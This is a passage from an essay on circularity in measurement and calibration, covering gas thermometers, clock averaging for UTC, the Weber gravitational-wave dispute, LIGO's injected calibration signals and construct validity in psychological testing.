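1. The models treat both procedures as measuring the same quantity.
2. The calibrators correct each procedure for the systematic errors that its model includes.
3. The corrected results agree to within the uncertainty that the models allow.

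Tal holds that nobody can settle any one of three questions without the other two: whether two procedures measure the same thing, whether their results agree, and what corrections the results need. Whether the results agree depends on the corrections, and the corrections make sense only if both procedures measure the same thing.

This reasoning is circular, but results can still conflict with it. Suppose that, after correction, a mercury thermometer gives 50.0 ± 0.2 °C and a gas thermometer gives 50.9 ± 0.3 °C for the same bath. The ranges do not overlap, so something in the models must change. The calibrators could widen both uncertainties to half a degree, but then they would be claiming to know less about the bath's temperature. They could also invent a correction that closes the gap, but it might fail either of two requirements described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: the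 models must fit background theory about the quantity, and the outcomes must be consistent across different instruments and environments.

The account also defines accuracy without requiring access to true values. Given the data and their background knowledge, people could reasonably attribute a range of values to the quantity, and the narrower that range is, the more accurate the result.

### Correcting gas thermometers

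In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought that the practical side of thermometry was in excellent shape. Thomson, in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, complained instead about its theory. He wanted a scale that did not depend on mercury, air or any other particular substance, and he found one in the theory of heat engines. A heat engine takes in heat at a hot place, turns some of it into work and gives out the rest at a colder place. For a perfect engine, with no friction and no leaks, Thomson's definition of 1854 makes the ratio of the two temperatures equal to the ratio of the two amounts of heat:

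T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

If a perfect engine takes in 1,366 units of heat at the boiling point of water and gives out 1,000 at the melting point of ice, the absolute temperature of the boiling point is 1.366 times that of the melting point. If the two points are 100 degrees apart, ice melts at about 273 degrees and water boils at about 373.

Thomson could choose what to define. On his 1848 scale, a unit of heat yields the same amount of work for every degree it descends. In modern terms, that scale follows the logarithm of the 1854 temperature, so, like Dalton's numbering, it has no lowest value.

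Nobody can build a perfect engine, but a gas can take its place. In an *ideal gas*, all the heat absorbed during expansion at a constant temperature turns into work, and the pressure multiplied by the volume is exactly proportional to absolute temperature. Real gases come close to this. Thomson and James Joule measured how close by letting gas flow through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would come out as warm as it went in, but most real gases come out slightly cooler. Joule and Thomson measured this cooling with an uncorrected thermometer and used the results to work out the corrections.

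NYU describes how Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier later handled this, starting from a modified gas law:

pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³.

Here p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, p₀ standard pressure and T₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. The small number φ measures how far the gas departs from the ideal. T and φ are each needed to calculate the other.

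Suppose that gas at standard pressure takes up 1.5 times the volume it had in melting ice, and that T₀ is 273.15.

1. Ignoring φ gives a first estimate of 1.5 × 273.15 = 409.725.
2. At that temperature φ is 0.000348, and in melting ice it is 0.001173. The corrected estimate is 409.725 × (1 − 0.001173) / (1 − 0.000348), or about 409.387.
3. Putting 409.387 into the formula for φ changes the estimate by less than 0.0004.
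4. Another round changes it by less than a millionth of a degree.

The calculation settles quickly because φ is small. An error of a third of a degree in T hardly changes φ, and a slight change in φ hardly changes T. For the same reason, the circularity in Joule and Thomson's experiment causes little error. If their thermometers overstated the cooling by 1%, φ would be 1% too large, but the final temperature would be wrong by only about 0.003 degrees.

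Joule and Thomson stopped after one round of correction. In their table, the air thermometer reads 0.04 degrees too high at 40 °C, 0.06 too low at 140 °C and 0.41 too low at 300 °C. The correction near 140 °C is smaller than in the example above because their scale is also fixed at the steam point. They put melting ice at 273.7, and later work revised this to 273.15.

Repeated correction can converge on a wrong value. If the constant 0.001173 were twice as large, the estimates would converge almost as fast, but to a temperature about a third of a degree lower. Comparing different gases is a better check. Each gas has its own φ, and Chang points out that the corrected readings should converge on the same value for every gas, since absolute temperature is not supposed to depend on the substance. Two of Regnault's thermometers, filled with different gases, differed by three degrees near 320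 °C. If correcting both did not close the gap, something would be wrong with the corrections or the theory behind them.

Chang holds that an abstract concept such as absolute temperature has no values until people have successfully connected it to physical operations, so he does not describe repeated correction as getting closer to values that already existed. But the calculation works equally well for a realist, who can say that the gas was at 409.387 before anyone corrected anything.

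### Averaging clocks

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) is the standard for the world's civil clocks. It depends on the second, which scientists define as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom at absolute zero. No laboratory can hold caesium at absolute zero, so physicists use models to correct the readings of their caesium standards. According to Isaac, who follows Tal's study of timekeeping, these primary standards are too complex to run continuously, and laboratories use them to calibrate simpler atomic clocks that can. UTC is calculated after the fact from a weighted average of the simpler clocks. The better a clock has matched earlier calculations of UTC, the more weight it gets.

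This arrangement works well if the clocks go wrong independently. A clock that drifts from the others loses influence, and the errors of the rest partly cancel. But if most of the clocks share a drift, the same rule can make the timekeeping less accurate.

Take five clocks and a simplified version of the rule. Four of them gain 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) a day, and the fifth keeps perfect time. With equal weights, the average gains 8 nanoseconds a day. The four fast clocks differ from this average by 2 and the good clock by 8. If each clock's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its difference from the last average, every fast clock now gets 16 times the weight of the good one. Repeating the calculation gives:

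| Round | Weight of the good clock | Daily gain of the average, in nanoseconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 20% | 8 |
| First reweighting | 1.5% | 9.85 |
| Second reweighting | 0.006% | 9.999 |

The average becomes steadier as it gets worse, and the only accurate clock ends up with almost no say in it.

Suppose instead that the four clocks keep perfect time and the fifth loses 10 nanoseconds a day. Each comparison between two clocks gives the same result as before, so the weights are the same too, and this time the rule has correctly excluded a bad clock. If clock i gains rᵢ = d + eᵢ a day, where d is the shared drift and eᵢ is the clock's own error, then

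rᵢ − rⱼ = eᵢ − eⱼ.

The drift d cancels out of every comparison, so someone who had only the five clocks could not tell which of the two situations they were in.

A primary frequency standard can show whether an average of clocks is drifting. A perfect caesium standard counts about 794 trillion periods in a day. If the average gains 10 nanoseconds a day, it will reach the end of the day when the standard is still about 92 periods short of that count. The timekeepers can then adjust the average, which *Caesium Seconds* (2020), a philosophy course blog, calls "steering". The comparison is useful because the caesium standard does not get its rate from the average. If the laboratory had set the standard to match the average, the standard would have drifted too, and its count would have looked right.

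Caesium standards can share errors as well. Thermal radiation from a room-temperature apparatus shifts the frequency of the atoms inside it, always in the same direction. Physicists have to calculate the shift from atomic theory and subtract it.

Tal does not regard UTC as an estimate of a quantity that exists independently of human minds. According to Isaac, Tal grants that keeping the clocks stable takes empirical knowledge, but thinks this knowledge is primarily about how instruments behave. Tal also thinks it a mistake to divide that stability into a part due to people and a part due to nature. Isaac acknowledges that UTC may be an unusual case, because the length of the second is a matter of definition and UTC mainly serves to coordinate activities around the world. Still, the people who chose the definition had no choice about whether four clocks would drift away from the caesium atoms.

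### A network with one shared error

The five clocks illustrate the main objection to coherentism. Instruments, models and theories can fit together well because they are right or because they all share the same mistake. *Coherentism*, a chapter comparing theories of justification, says that coherentists have serious difficulty giving the world a role in justification because they define their position by opposing foundations. Jalloh adds that if every part of a network helps support every other part, serious doubt about one part can spread to the whole.

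Such doubt naturally starts with Tal's first condition. Suppose an oral thermometer gives 37.0 °C for a patient and an infrared thermometer pointed at the forehead gives 36.2 °C. The infrared thermometer may be reading 0.8 degrees low, or it may be correctly measuring skin temperature, which is a different quantity. A calibrator who adds 0.8 degrees to its readings assumes that both instruments measure internal body temperature. Tal calls this the *common quantity assumption* and admits that agreement after calibration is not independent evidence for it, because the calibrators relied on it to make the corrections. Testing it separately would take another calibration, which would need its own common quantity assumption.

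Tal doesn't think this makes the assumption arbitrary. Scientists keep it as long as it helps them use one concept for many procedures and keep their theories simple, and they can give it up if the corrections become too strange. But judging by simplicity might not reveal an error that all the procedures share.

The risk is greatest when scientists extend a scale. They calibrate a new instrument where its range overlaps with an old one's, and then use it beyond the old one's range. Good agreement in the overlap doesn't guarantee accuracy beyond it. Regnault's crystal-glass thermometer nearly matched the air thermometer at 150 °C but not at 350 °C, and nobody would have detected the discrepancy without a second instrument that worked at 350 °C.

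Jalloh's reply is that the common quantity assumption can have some support from outside the circle. *Dimensional homogeneity* is the principle that both sides of a physical equation must have the same dimensions, meaning the same combination of basic quantities such as mass (M), length (L) and time (T). Pressure, for instance, is force divided by area, and has the dimensions M/(LT²). In a mercury pressure gauge, the pressure is the height of the column times the density of mercury times the acceleration due to gravity. The dimensions of that product are

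L × M/L³ × L/T² = M/(LT²),

so they match. If they had not, the gauge's model could not be a model of something that measures pressure. Nobody has to trust a reading from the gauge to do this check.

Jalloh's main example comes from Percy Bridgman, a leading experimenter on high pressures and the founder of operationalism. At high pressures, spring gauges give different readings depending on whether the pressure is rising or falling, so Bridgman instead used the electrical resistance of metals, which usually falls as the pressure rises. He could fit a curve to the readings, but he warned that the formula was doubtful far outside the range of his data. Pressure changes the size of the metal and its container as well as how well the metal conducts, and both affect the resistance. To separate these effects, Bridgman had to know how compressible the materials were.

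A theory by the physicist Max Born treated the forces in certain crystals as electrical. If metals were similar, their compressibility should depend on the charge of the electron, e, and the distance between atoms, δ. Compressibility has the dimensions of one divided by pressure, LT²/M. Since e² has the dimensions ML³/T², the combination δ⁴/e² has the dimensions

L⁴ / (ML³/T²) = LT²/M,

which is what compressibility requires. Bridgman took this as presumptive evidence for the theory, because it generally takes three quantities to build a fourth with given dimensions, and here two were enough. The formula also gave roughly the right size. Jalloh does not count the size as independent evidence, but does count the match in dimensions, because it does not depend on how the gauge works or on the details of the crystal. In Jalloh's view, it supported Bridgman's correction for compressibility, and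 so also the claim that the corrected gauge measured pressure.

This is a real check, since the dimensions might not have matched, but it is a weak one. Jalloh says that equal dimensions are necessary but not sufficient for two quantities to be the same. Energy and torque, for example, have the same dimensions but are different quantities. Dimensions also leave out pure numbers, so a gauge that reads 5% too high at every pressure would still pass. And a calibrator who fits a curve from resistance to pressure can make the dimensions match by giving the fitted constant whatever units it needs. The check is only informative when the constant comes from a physical theory, as in Bridgman's argument about compressibility. Jalloh accepts that dimensional models depend on theory too, and does not claim to have answered scepticism about coherentism in general. In the clock example, checking for dimensional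 homogeneity would not help, because a drifting clock and a perfect one both measure time.

### Isaac's argument for fixed points

Isaac accepts that scientists rely on circles of theory and measurement, but argues that successful measurement still reveals something about the world that does not depend on human interests. The argument rests on the convergence and precision of successful measurement.

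Measurements converge when methods that rely on different theoretical assumptions give the same value. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, which is a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, using Albert Einstein's theory of how molecules knock the grains about. Robert Millikan watched charged drops of oil moving through air and worked out the charge of one electron. The charge of a whole mole of electrons was already known, so dividing one by the other gives the number of electrons in a mole. With modern figures in coulombs, the unit of charge, this is

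96,485 / (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹) = 6.02 × 10²³.

Millikan's experiment relied on a theory of how spheres move through a fluid. Brownian motion, which was Perrin's evidence, was only a source of noise in it. Other physicists got similar values for Avogadro's number from the radiation of hot bodies and from the blue of the sky. It is hard to see how one mistake could have led all these methods to the same wrong value. Isaac points out that every method assumed matter is made of particles, so their agreement is not independent evidence for that, but none of them assumed the value of Avogadro's number.

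A measurement is precise, in Isaac's sense, if repeating it gives nearly the same result. Early measurements of Avogadro's number typically had two or three significant figures, and different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude. Millikan had four figures by 1911, and physicists had at least nine by 2014. Isaac contrasts this with classification, where scientists can deal with a case that doesn't fit by changing the category, as astronomers did when they stopped counting Pluto as a planet. Scientists have less freedom with numbers. Gay-Lussac found boiling points 1.2 degrees apart in glass and metal vessels, and redefining boiling does not shrink that gap. Experimenters can restrict the fixed point to metal vessels, but this only helps if the boiling temperature is steadier in them.

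Isaac calls the resulting view *fixed-point realism*. On this view, successful measurements truly represent stable points in the world, such as the freezing point of oxygen, and the pattern of distances between the points describes them completely. Theories about what temperature is may change without altering that pattern.

A coherentist can answer that precision alone proves little, since the average of the five clocks was extremely steady and still wrong. In a real case, the value Millikan published for the electron's charge in 1913 was precise but about 0.6% too low, largely because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Physicists found the error after a different method, using X-rays and crystals, gave a different answer. This counts in favour of convergence, but it also suggests that the value of convergence depends on how much the methods differ. Two oil-drop experiments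 that use the same figure for viscosity provide little more evidence about that figure than one.

Coherentists can also accept convergence without accepting realism. Tal's account already requires results to agree across different instruments and models, and nobody can bring about that agreement just by deciding on it. Isaac takes the agreement as evidence for a feature of the world, whereas Tal might say it mainly shows that a group of procedures and models works together reliably. Isaac's reading seems more natural for Avogadro's number, because a regularity among instruments does not explain why such different instruments produce the same number.

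The distances between fixed points are harder to defend. On Dalton's scale, a bath at 50 °C reads about 54, so it is no longer halfway between melting ice and boiling water. Thermometers marked in Dalton's way would be just as precise and consistent as ordinary ones. Thomson's 1854 definition supports the ordinary scale, but his 1848 definition does not. A realist can say that the ice, the bath and the boiling water each give a repeatable reading and come in that order on every scale. To say that the bath is exactly halfway between the other two, the realist must first choose a scale.

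## The experimenters' regress and calibration with known signals

Early thermometer makers knew that fires are hotter than snow, so an instrument that showed no difference between them was plainly broken. Physicists looking for something that nobody has ever detected have no such easy test for their instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that this leaves them in a circle, which he called the *experimenters' regress*. His main example was the early search for gravitational waves, ripples that stretch and squeeze space. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that violent events such as collisions between black holes produce these waves.

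### Collins's argument

Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, quotes the core of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists have to build a good detector and look.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a signal if such waves reach the Earth, and no signal if they don't.
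4. Nobody knows which of these is correct until a good detector has shown it.
5. No test that is independent of the detector's results can settle whether the detector is good.

The first four premises mean that physicists can't recognise a good detector without knowing the answer, which they need a good detector to find. Premise 5 rules out the obvious way around this. Repeating the experiment doesn't help either, in Collins's view, because experimenting is a skill that nobody can write down completely. If a second team finds nothing, there may be no waves, or the team may have built a poor detector. Collins concluded that scientists end such disputes by negotiation, in which careers, reputations and interests count.

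### Weber's bars

In the late 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung a large aluminium bar from a wire in a vacuum. A passing gravitational wave should make such a bar ring faintly, and crystals attached to the bar turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. Heat makes a bar vibrate too, so Weber ran two bars far apart and counted the moments when both signals jumped at the same time. Some of these coincidences happen by chance. To estimate how many, Weber shifted one record in time against the other, so that only chance coincidences remained. If the unshifted records contained more coincidences than the shifted ones, something had probably disturbed both bars at once. In 1969 Weber claimed to have detected about seven peaks a day.

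Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, puts the rate Weber reported at about a thousand times the rate that physicists had calculated from general relativity. Weber also reported that the events followed a 24-hour cycle, matching the times when the bars pointed at the centre of the galaxy, which at first made the claim more credible. But the Earth does not block gravitational waves, so the cycle should have lasted 12 hours, and the pattern later disappeared.

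Six other experiments found no gravitational waves. According to Feiten, Weber criticised all six, and Weber's critics found fault with five of them. The detectors differed in their materials, electronics and statistical methods, and any of these differences might explain a failure to detect waves. If a detector responded to a different range of frequencies from Weber's, it might have found nothing only because the waves were within Weber's range. The critics could say that Weber had mistaken noise for a signal, or had adjusted the threshold for counting a peak until the result looked good.

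The physicists Collins interviewed cited reasons for trusting or distrusting an experiment that included the size of the university and the experimenter's past failures and nationality. Collins inferred that no scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten objects that this does not follow, because people can use unscientific reasons even when good scientific ones exist.

### Injecting a pulse

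The philosopher and historian of physics Allan Franklin rejects premise 5. He argues that physicists can calibrate a detector with a *surrogate signal*, a substitute whose properties they know without relying on that detector. Weber's critics sent small pulses of known energy into their bars and checked whether the detector and its analysis program registered them.

Suppose a detector registers 90 out of 100 injected pulses. If gravitational waves of the same energy arrive at a rate of R a day, and the detector registers a fraction p of them, then in t days it should register

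N = pRt.

If seven waves arrive each day for ten days and p is 0.9, N is 63. If the detector then registers nothing, there are almost certainly not seven waves a day, leaving noise aside. N would have to be about 3 or less, and p about 0.04 or less, for the detector to have a 5% chance of registering nothing. Anyone who still believes in the seven waves must therefore hold that the detector is more than twenty times as likely to register a pulse as a wave.

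The critics' detectors registered the pulses. According to Franklin, Weber's did not, and neither did the critics' when they analysed the data with Weber's preferred nonlinear algorithm instead of their own linear one. Weber admitted that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses, which is what most physicists expected gravitational waves to be. But the nonlinear one found more events in his data, so he concluded that the waves must be longer than expected. This is close to the circle Collins describes, because Weber justified the algorithm by the events it found, while relying on the algorithm as evidence that those events were real. The physicist Ronald Drever looked for longer pulses and found none.

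Franklin's case also rests on evidence other than the pulses. The critics exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. They also ran Weber's preferred algorithm on their own data and still found no waves. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose records were four hours apart.

### What the pulse has to resemble

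Collins replies that calibration assumes a "near identity of effect" between the surrogate force and a gravitational wave, and that one can dispute this assumption. It is usually too obvious to mention, but here researchers disagreed about it. Weber's critics pushed on the bar with an electrical force, and Feiten reports that one researcher objected that a push at one end is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar. This researcher tried to calibrate with the gravity of a small rotating bar instead. Collins thinks that Weber weakened his own position by accepting the electrical pulses, and could have held out longer by refusing them. Weber could have refused the rotating bar too, since its pull on a nearby detector is not a wave that has travelled across space.

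Franklin must therefore assume that a gravitational wave affects the bar, and passes through the analysis, in much the same way as a pulse of the same energy. In 1970 Weber suggested that it might not, because a bar might hold stored energy that a wave could release, making the detector far more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever and colleagues injected pulses too weak to detect, and in two months none of them became detectable. They also sent in trains of five equal pulses, expecting any stored energy to amplify the early ones most, and saw no significant change in height from one to the next. A defender of Weber's theory could still say that only real waves release the energy, but the only evidence for that property of gravitational waves was Weber's disputed events.

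The argument from the four-hour mistake does not depend on this premise. A gravitational wave of any shape should cross both bars within a fraction of a second, so an excess of coincidences between records taken four hours apart cannot come from gravitational waves. Weber had accidentally tested his analysis on data with no real coincidences, and he still found an excess. This shows that his procedure could produce a positive result without any waves, though it does not prove that every event he reported was noise.

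In a long defence published in 1976, Weber reported that the excess of coincidences persisted at several thresholds, reaching more than four standard deviations at some of them, which would rarely happen by chance. Franklin found that nobody had tried to answer this, and says that checking it might have required another physicist to reanalyse Weber's data. But in 1978 Kafka and Schnupp reported on an experiment as similar to Weber's as they could make it. They found no sign of waves with either a linear algorithm or a close approximation to Weber's.

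Collins describes the end of the dispute, around 1975, in terms of rhetoric. The critics' results were ambiguous, since each could mean that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. Then the physicist Richard Garwin published an unambiguous rejection, and others followed. One of the critics told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no waves "would have just sunk without trace". Collins also says that Franklin misreads him and that he never argued that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

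Collins and Franklin therefore disagree less than they seem to. Collins seems right that the calibration pulses could not have forced Weber to give up, and that forceful publication helped to end the argument. But Franklin better explains why Weber's critics deserved to win. Their checks relied on different assumptions, so a defender of Weber needed a separate excuse for each check.

### Thermometers and air pumps

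The premise about resemblance causes less trouble with ordinary instruments, such as a mercury thermometer used to test whether an iron rod expands when heated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) recounts that Franklin and colleagues avoid circularity by first calibrating the thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer. If mercury did not expand, its column would stay still while the gas pressure rose.

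This solution assumes that the gas's pressure is proportional to its absolute temperature, and that the evidence for this does not come from the expansion of heated objects. The gas measurement is not entirely independent of thermal expansion, because the vessel also expands a little. For ordinary glass, ignoring this would cause an error of about one degree at 100 °C, far too small to hide whether mercury expands. The experimenter must also assume that the thermometer behaves the same beside the rod as it did during calibration. But a warm bath and a warm rod are both familiar, and nobody has a rival theory in which they affect mercury differently.

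The gas thermometer's own premise also needs support, so the regress may only have moved back a step. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, accepts that every calibration relies on earlier procedures. In practice, physicists stop at some assumption, which they hold tentatively and can revise if later results go against it. Boyd denies that this is circular, because a useful calibration relies on a signal other than the one the experiment is designed to detect.

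Boyd also describes a dispute from the 1660s that went on partly because nobody made such a check. Christiaan Huygens built an air pump modelled on Robert Boyle's and put a tube of water in it. When he removed the dissolved air from the water first, the column stayed up even after pumping. Huygens took this as a sign that his pump worked well, but Boyle thought it was faulty. Robert Hooke got the same result in London in 1663, but Boyle pointed out that there was no gauge to show how much air was left, and suspected that enough remained to hold up three or four feet of water.

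Nauenberg, who repeated the experiment with a modern pump and published the results in 2015, estimated that pumps of that period left more than 0.15 of an atmosphere behind. One atmosphere supports about 10.3 metres of water, so the remaining air could support about 1.5 metres, or five feet. Boyle's suspicion was reasonable, and experimenters could have tested it with a gauge without first assuming how the water should behave.

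Physicists can't always finish calibrating before they start measuring. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, argues that calibration and measurement are closely and systematically interrelated at this particle accelerator. Physicists there keep adjusting the detectors during the experiment, for example with decays of the Z boson, a particle whose mass physicists had already measured precisely at earlier accelerators. Records of these decays come from the same collisions in which they look for new particles. Perovic thinks Franklin therefore has to give up a strict separation between calibrating and measuring, but the regress still doesn't follow. This seems right in the Z boson example, because the reference value comes from other machines and doesn't depend on whether physicists find the new particle they hoped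 for.

### Planted signals at LIGO

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. Each sends laser light along two perpendicular arms four kilometres long, with mirrors at the ends. A gravitational wave changes the difference in length between the arms, typically by around 10⁻¹⁸ metres. LIGO first detected a gravitational wave in 2015.

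Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, describe how LIGO tests the whole system with *hardware injections*. Physicists calculate the wave that an event such as the merger of two black holes would produce, and the force on a mirror that would mimic it. A second laser applies that force through the pressure of its light, and a sensor measures the reflected light to determine the actual force. The control system reacts much as it would to a wave, and the usual analysis programs search the data. If they miss the signal or get the black holes' masses wrong, there is a fault in the detector or the analysis. The test also shows whether one detector's output has the wrong sign. A *software injection*, which adds a signal to data already recorded, tests only the analysis.

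An analyst who knows that a signal is there may keep adjusting the search until it turns up. To prevent this, LIGO's earlier detectors also had *blind injections*, fake signals that only a small team knew about. In September 2010 such a team planted one resembling the merger of two dense stars or black holes. The other scientists found it, studied it for months and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before the team told them in March 2011 that it was fake. This tested people's judgement as well as the programs. Biwer and colleagues report that nobody made blind injections during the first run of the improved detectors, and that there were no plans for more. Researchers can test a language-model judge similarly by planting errors in the answers it marks.

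Planted signals sometimes surprise people even when they are not secret. LIGO also injects simulated signals from spinning neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars, throughout an observing run. *Search for gravitational waves from twelve young supernova remnants* (2020) reports a candidate signal from one of its targets that turned out to be one of these simulated signals.

Injections show whether the system misses signals, but not how often it mistakes noise for a signal. LIGO estimates that rate with a more thorough version of Weber's time shifts. *On the “Direct Detection” of Gravitational Waves* (Elder 2024) explains that physicists took about 16 days of data from around the first detection and repeatedly shifted one detector's record against the other's in steps of a tenth of a second. About 14 million shifts gave them the equivalent of 608,000 years of data with no real coincidences.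 From this they estimated that noise would imitate an event like the first detection about once in 203,000 years. The estimate assumes that the noise at the two sites is unrelated. If a disturbance struck both sites at once, shifting the records would remove the coincidence, just as it does for a real wave.

Collins's objection about resemblance still stands. Biwer and colleagues acknowledge that a detector does not respond to a push on a mirror exactly as it does to a gravitational wave, but say that the difference is well understood and matters only at high frequencies. That understanding comes from theories of the detector and of gravitational waves. Keeping a planted signal secret doesn't answer the objection, because the signal is still a push on a mirror. Physicists also chose the shapes of the planted signals, so recovering every one of those signals does not show that LIGO would notice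 a wave with an unexpected shape.

The premise has much better support at LIGO than it had with Weber's bars, because physicists can test their model of the detector part by part. Elder quotes a LIGO scientist who says of the receiver that "since we built it, we know exactly how it works". But Weber had built his detector too, so having built a detector is not enough to support the premise.

### Comparing surrogates

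A surrogate can be tested by comparing it with a different one. In *A Tale of Two Calibrators*, Jones, Ross and colleagues (2026) compared the laser with a spinning rotor containing tungsten cylinders, whose gravity pulls on a mirror as they pass. The rotor descends from the small rotating bar of Weber's time. At one of the lower frequencies tested, its pull of about 19 trillionths of a newton should move the 40-kilogram mirror by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The experimenters ran the laser and the rotor together at frequencies 0.1 Hz apart, then swapped the frequencies in case the detector responded differently to each. For each device, they divided the signal LIGO registered by the signal they expected.

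The two ratios differed by about 0.5 to 1%. LIGO relies on the laser alone for its absolute calibration, so it would not have found this discrepancy without the rotor. But the comparison does not show which device is wrong, and the rotor's calculated force was uncertain by about 0.7 to 1%. Virgo, a detector in Italy, now relies on rotors instead. *The Virgo Newtonian calibration system for the O4 observing run* (2024) gives their uncertainty as 0.17%, which is lower than that of Virgo's laser method. Agreement between a laser and a rotor makes a mistake about the size of the push less likely. But both devices push a mirror, so their agreement can't show that a push has the same effect as a gravitational wave.

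Real gravitational waves can now serve as calibration signals, which avoids the question of whether an artificial signal resembles a real one. In *GW240925 and GW250207*, Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2026) calibrated detectors with two waves from September 2024 and February 2025, using the shape predicted by general relativity as the reference. This method assumes general relativity, which physicists also want to test with these detectors. If they corrected a detector until a wave had the predicted shape, they could not count that shape as evidence for the theory.

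*Bayesian Calibration of Gravitational-Wave Detectors Using Null Streams Without Waveform Assumptions* (2025) proposes a method that needs neither general relativity nor a predicted shape. It works for detectors arranged in a closed figure. With three in a triangle, for example, the signals that any gravitational wave produces should add up to zero:

h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 0.

If one detector reads 5% high, the sum is no longer zero and the error shows. But if all three read 5% high, the sum stays zero, so physicists would need a laser, a rotor or some other outside reference to find the error.

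## Validity of psychological tests and contaminated criteria

A psychologist cannot check an anxiety test by giving someone a measured dose of anxiety, because anxiety has no standard unit. LIGO's physicists, by contrast, can push a mirror with a force they have measured by other means. The test score is an indication and "this person is anxious" is the outcome, but no reference standard connects the two as a triple-point cell does for a thermometer. The difficulty first appeared with sensations, which at least have physical causes that people can measure.

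### Fechner's scale of sensation

In the mid-nineteenth century, the German scientist Gustav Fechner set out to measure the strength of sensations, such as how heavy a weight feels. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, explains that Fechner's task was circular because choosing the right way to measure sensation seemed to require already understanding it as a quantity.

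Fechner started from a finding by Ernst Heinrich Weber, who had studied the sense of touch. The smallest change in a stimulus that a person can notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus:

ΔR / R = c,

where R is the intensity of the stimulus, ΔR is the smallest noticeable change and c is a constant for each sense. If c is 2% for lifted weights, a person can just tell 100 g from 102 g, and 200 g from 204 g. Fechner took the change in sensation at this threshold, the *just noticeable difference*, as a unit. He assumed that all these units are equal and that they add up as grams do. The sensation E then grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

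E = z log R,

where z is another constant. It takes about 35 just noticeable differences to get from 100 g to 200 g and another 35 to get from 200 g to 400 g, so on Fechner's scale these two steps feel equally large.

The thresholds alone do not require this. Each just noticeable difference might multiply the sensation by 1.01 instead of adding a fixed amount. If 100 g then produces a sensation of 10 units, 200 g produces about 14.2 and 400 g about 20.1, so the second step feels larger. Both scales fit every threshold, much as the ordinary scale and Dalton's both fit Regnault's air thermometers.

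Fechner's critics complained that he had no independent evidence that his units were equal. In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to judge when one weight felt half as heavy as another, or one sound twice as loud. He concluded that just noticeable differences are not equal, and replaced Fechner's logarithm with a power law, which the 1.01 rule also gives. His method also makes an assumption, that people who say "twice as loud" are reporting a doubled sensation.

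Luchetti focuses on an assumption that drew less attention, that all people share the same physiology. Fechner's measuring instrument was the human body, often only his own. He repeated each comparison many times and treated the scatter statistically to account for variation in his judgement. But repetition couldn't show whether his nervous system differed from other people's, just as twenty readings couldn't show that the mercury tube had slipped. In Luchetti's view, Fechner relied on the assumption instead of standardising the instrument. It let him treat the relation between stimulus and sensation as stable enough to build a first scale, which later psychologists could test and correct.

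Luchetti warns against expecting the same success in the rest of psychology. Fechner could weigh his stimuli on a balance, but a questionnaire about anxiety has no stimulus that can be measured separately. People also understand the same question differently, and one person's understanding may change from day to day. Since a personality test is meant to find differences between people, its makers can hardly assume that everyone is alike.

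### Construct validity

The older way to validate a test was to compare it with a *criterion*, an outside measure of what the test is supposed to predict. Psychologists usually express the match as a correlation, a number that is 1 when two measures rise together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, point out that the criterion may be no better than the test. They imagine a test that treats counting the dots in a figure as a sign of compulsive rigidity, with a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. One easygoing patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates the patient as rigid, partly for straightening a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. Checking the psychiatrist's rating would take another criterion, which would itself need checking.

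Their alternative applies when no available criterion is good enough. A *construct* is a supposed attribute of people that psychologists expect to affect test performance. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures its construct. Evidence for it comes from a *nomological network*, a system of laws that link constructs to one another and to observable things.

In a hypothetical example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt students' thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition should correlate with career aims, so this evidence favours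 anxiety.

A test can gain more authority than the criterion that first supported it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would trust a child's IQ score of 135 over three teachers who complained that the child was stupid, and would look for what had distorted the teachers' judgement. They compare this to how thermometers replaced touch. But they give several reasons for trusting thermometers, such as steadier melting points and a theory of heat that explains why mercury expands, and offer no comparable list for Binet's scale.

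When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. A test's defenders can blame the theory or the experiment, and Duhem's point about groups of hypotheses gave De Luc's opponents similar latitude. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require fresh data after any change to the test or the theory, because a revision that fits the old results may have been designed to fit them. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

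### Does the trait have to exist?

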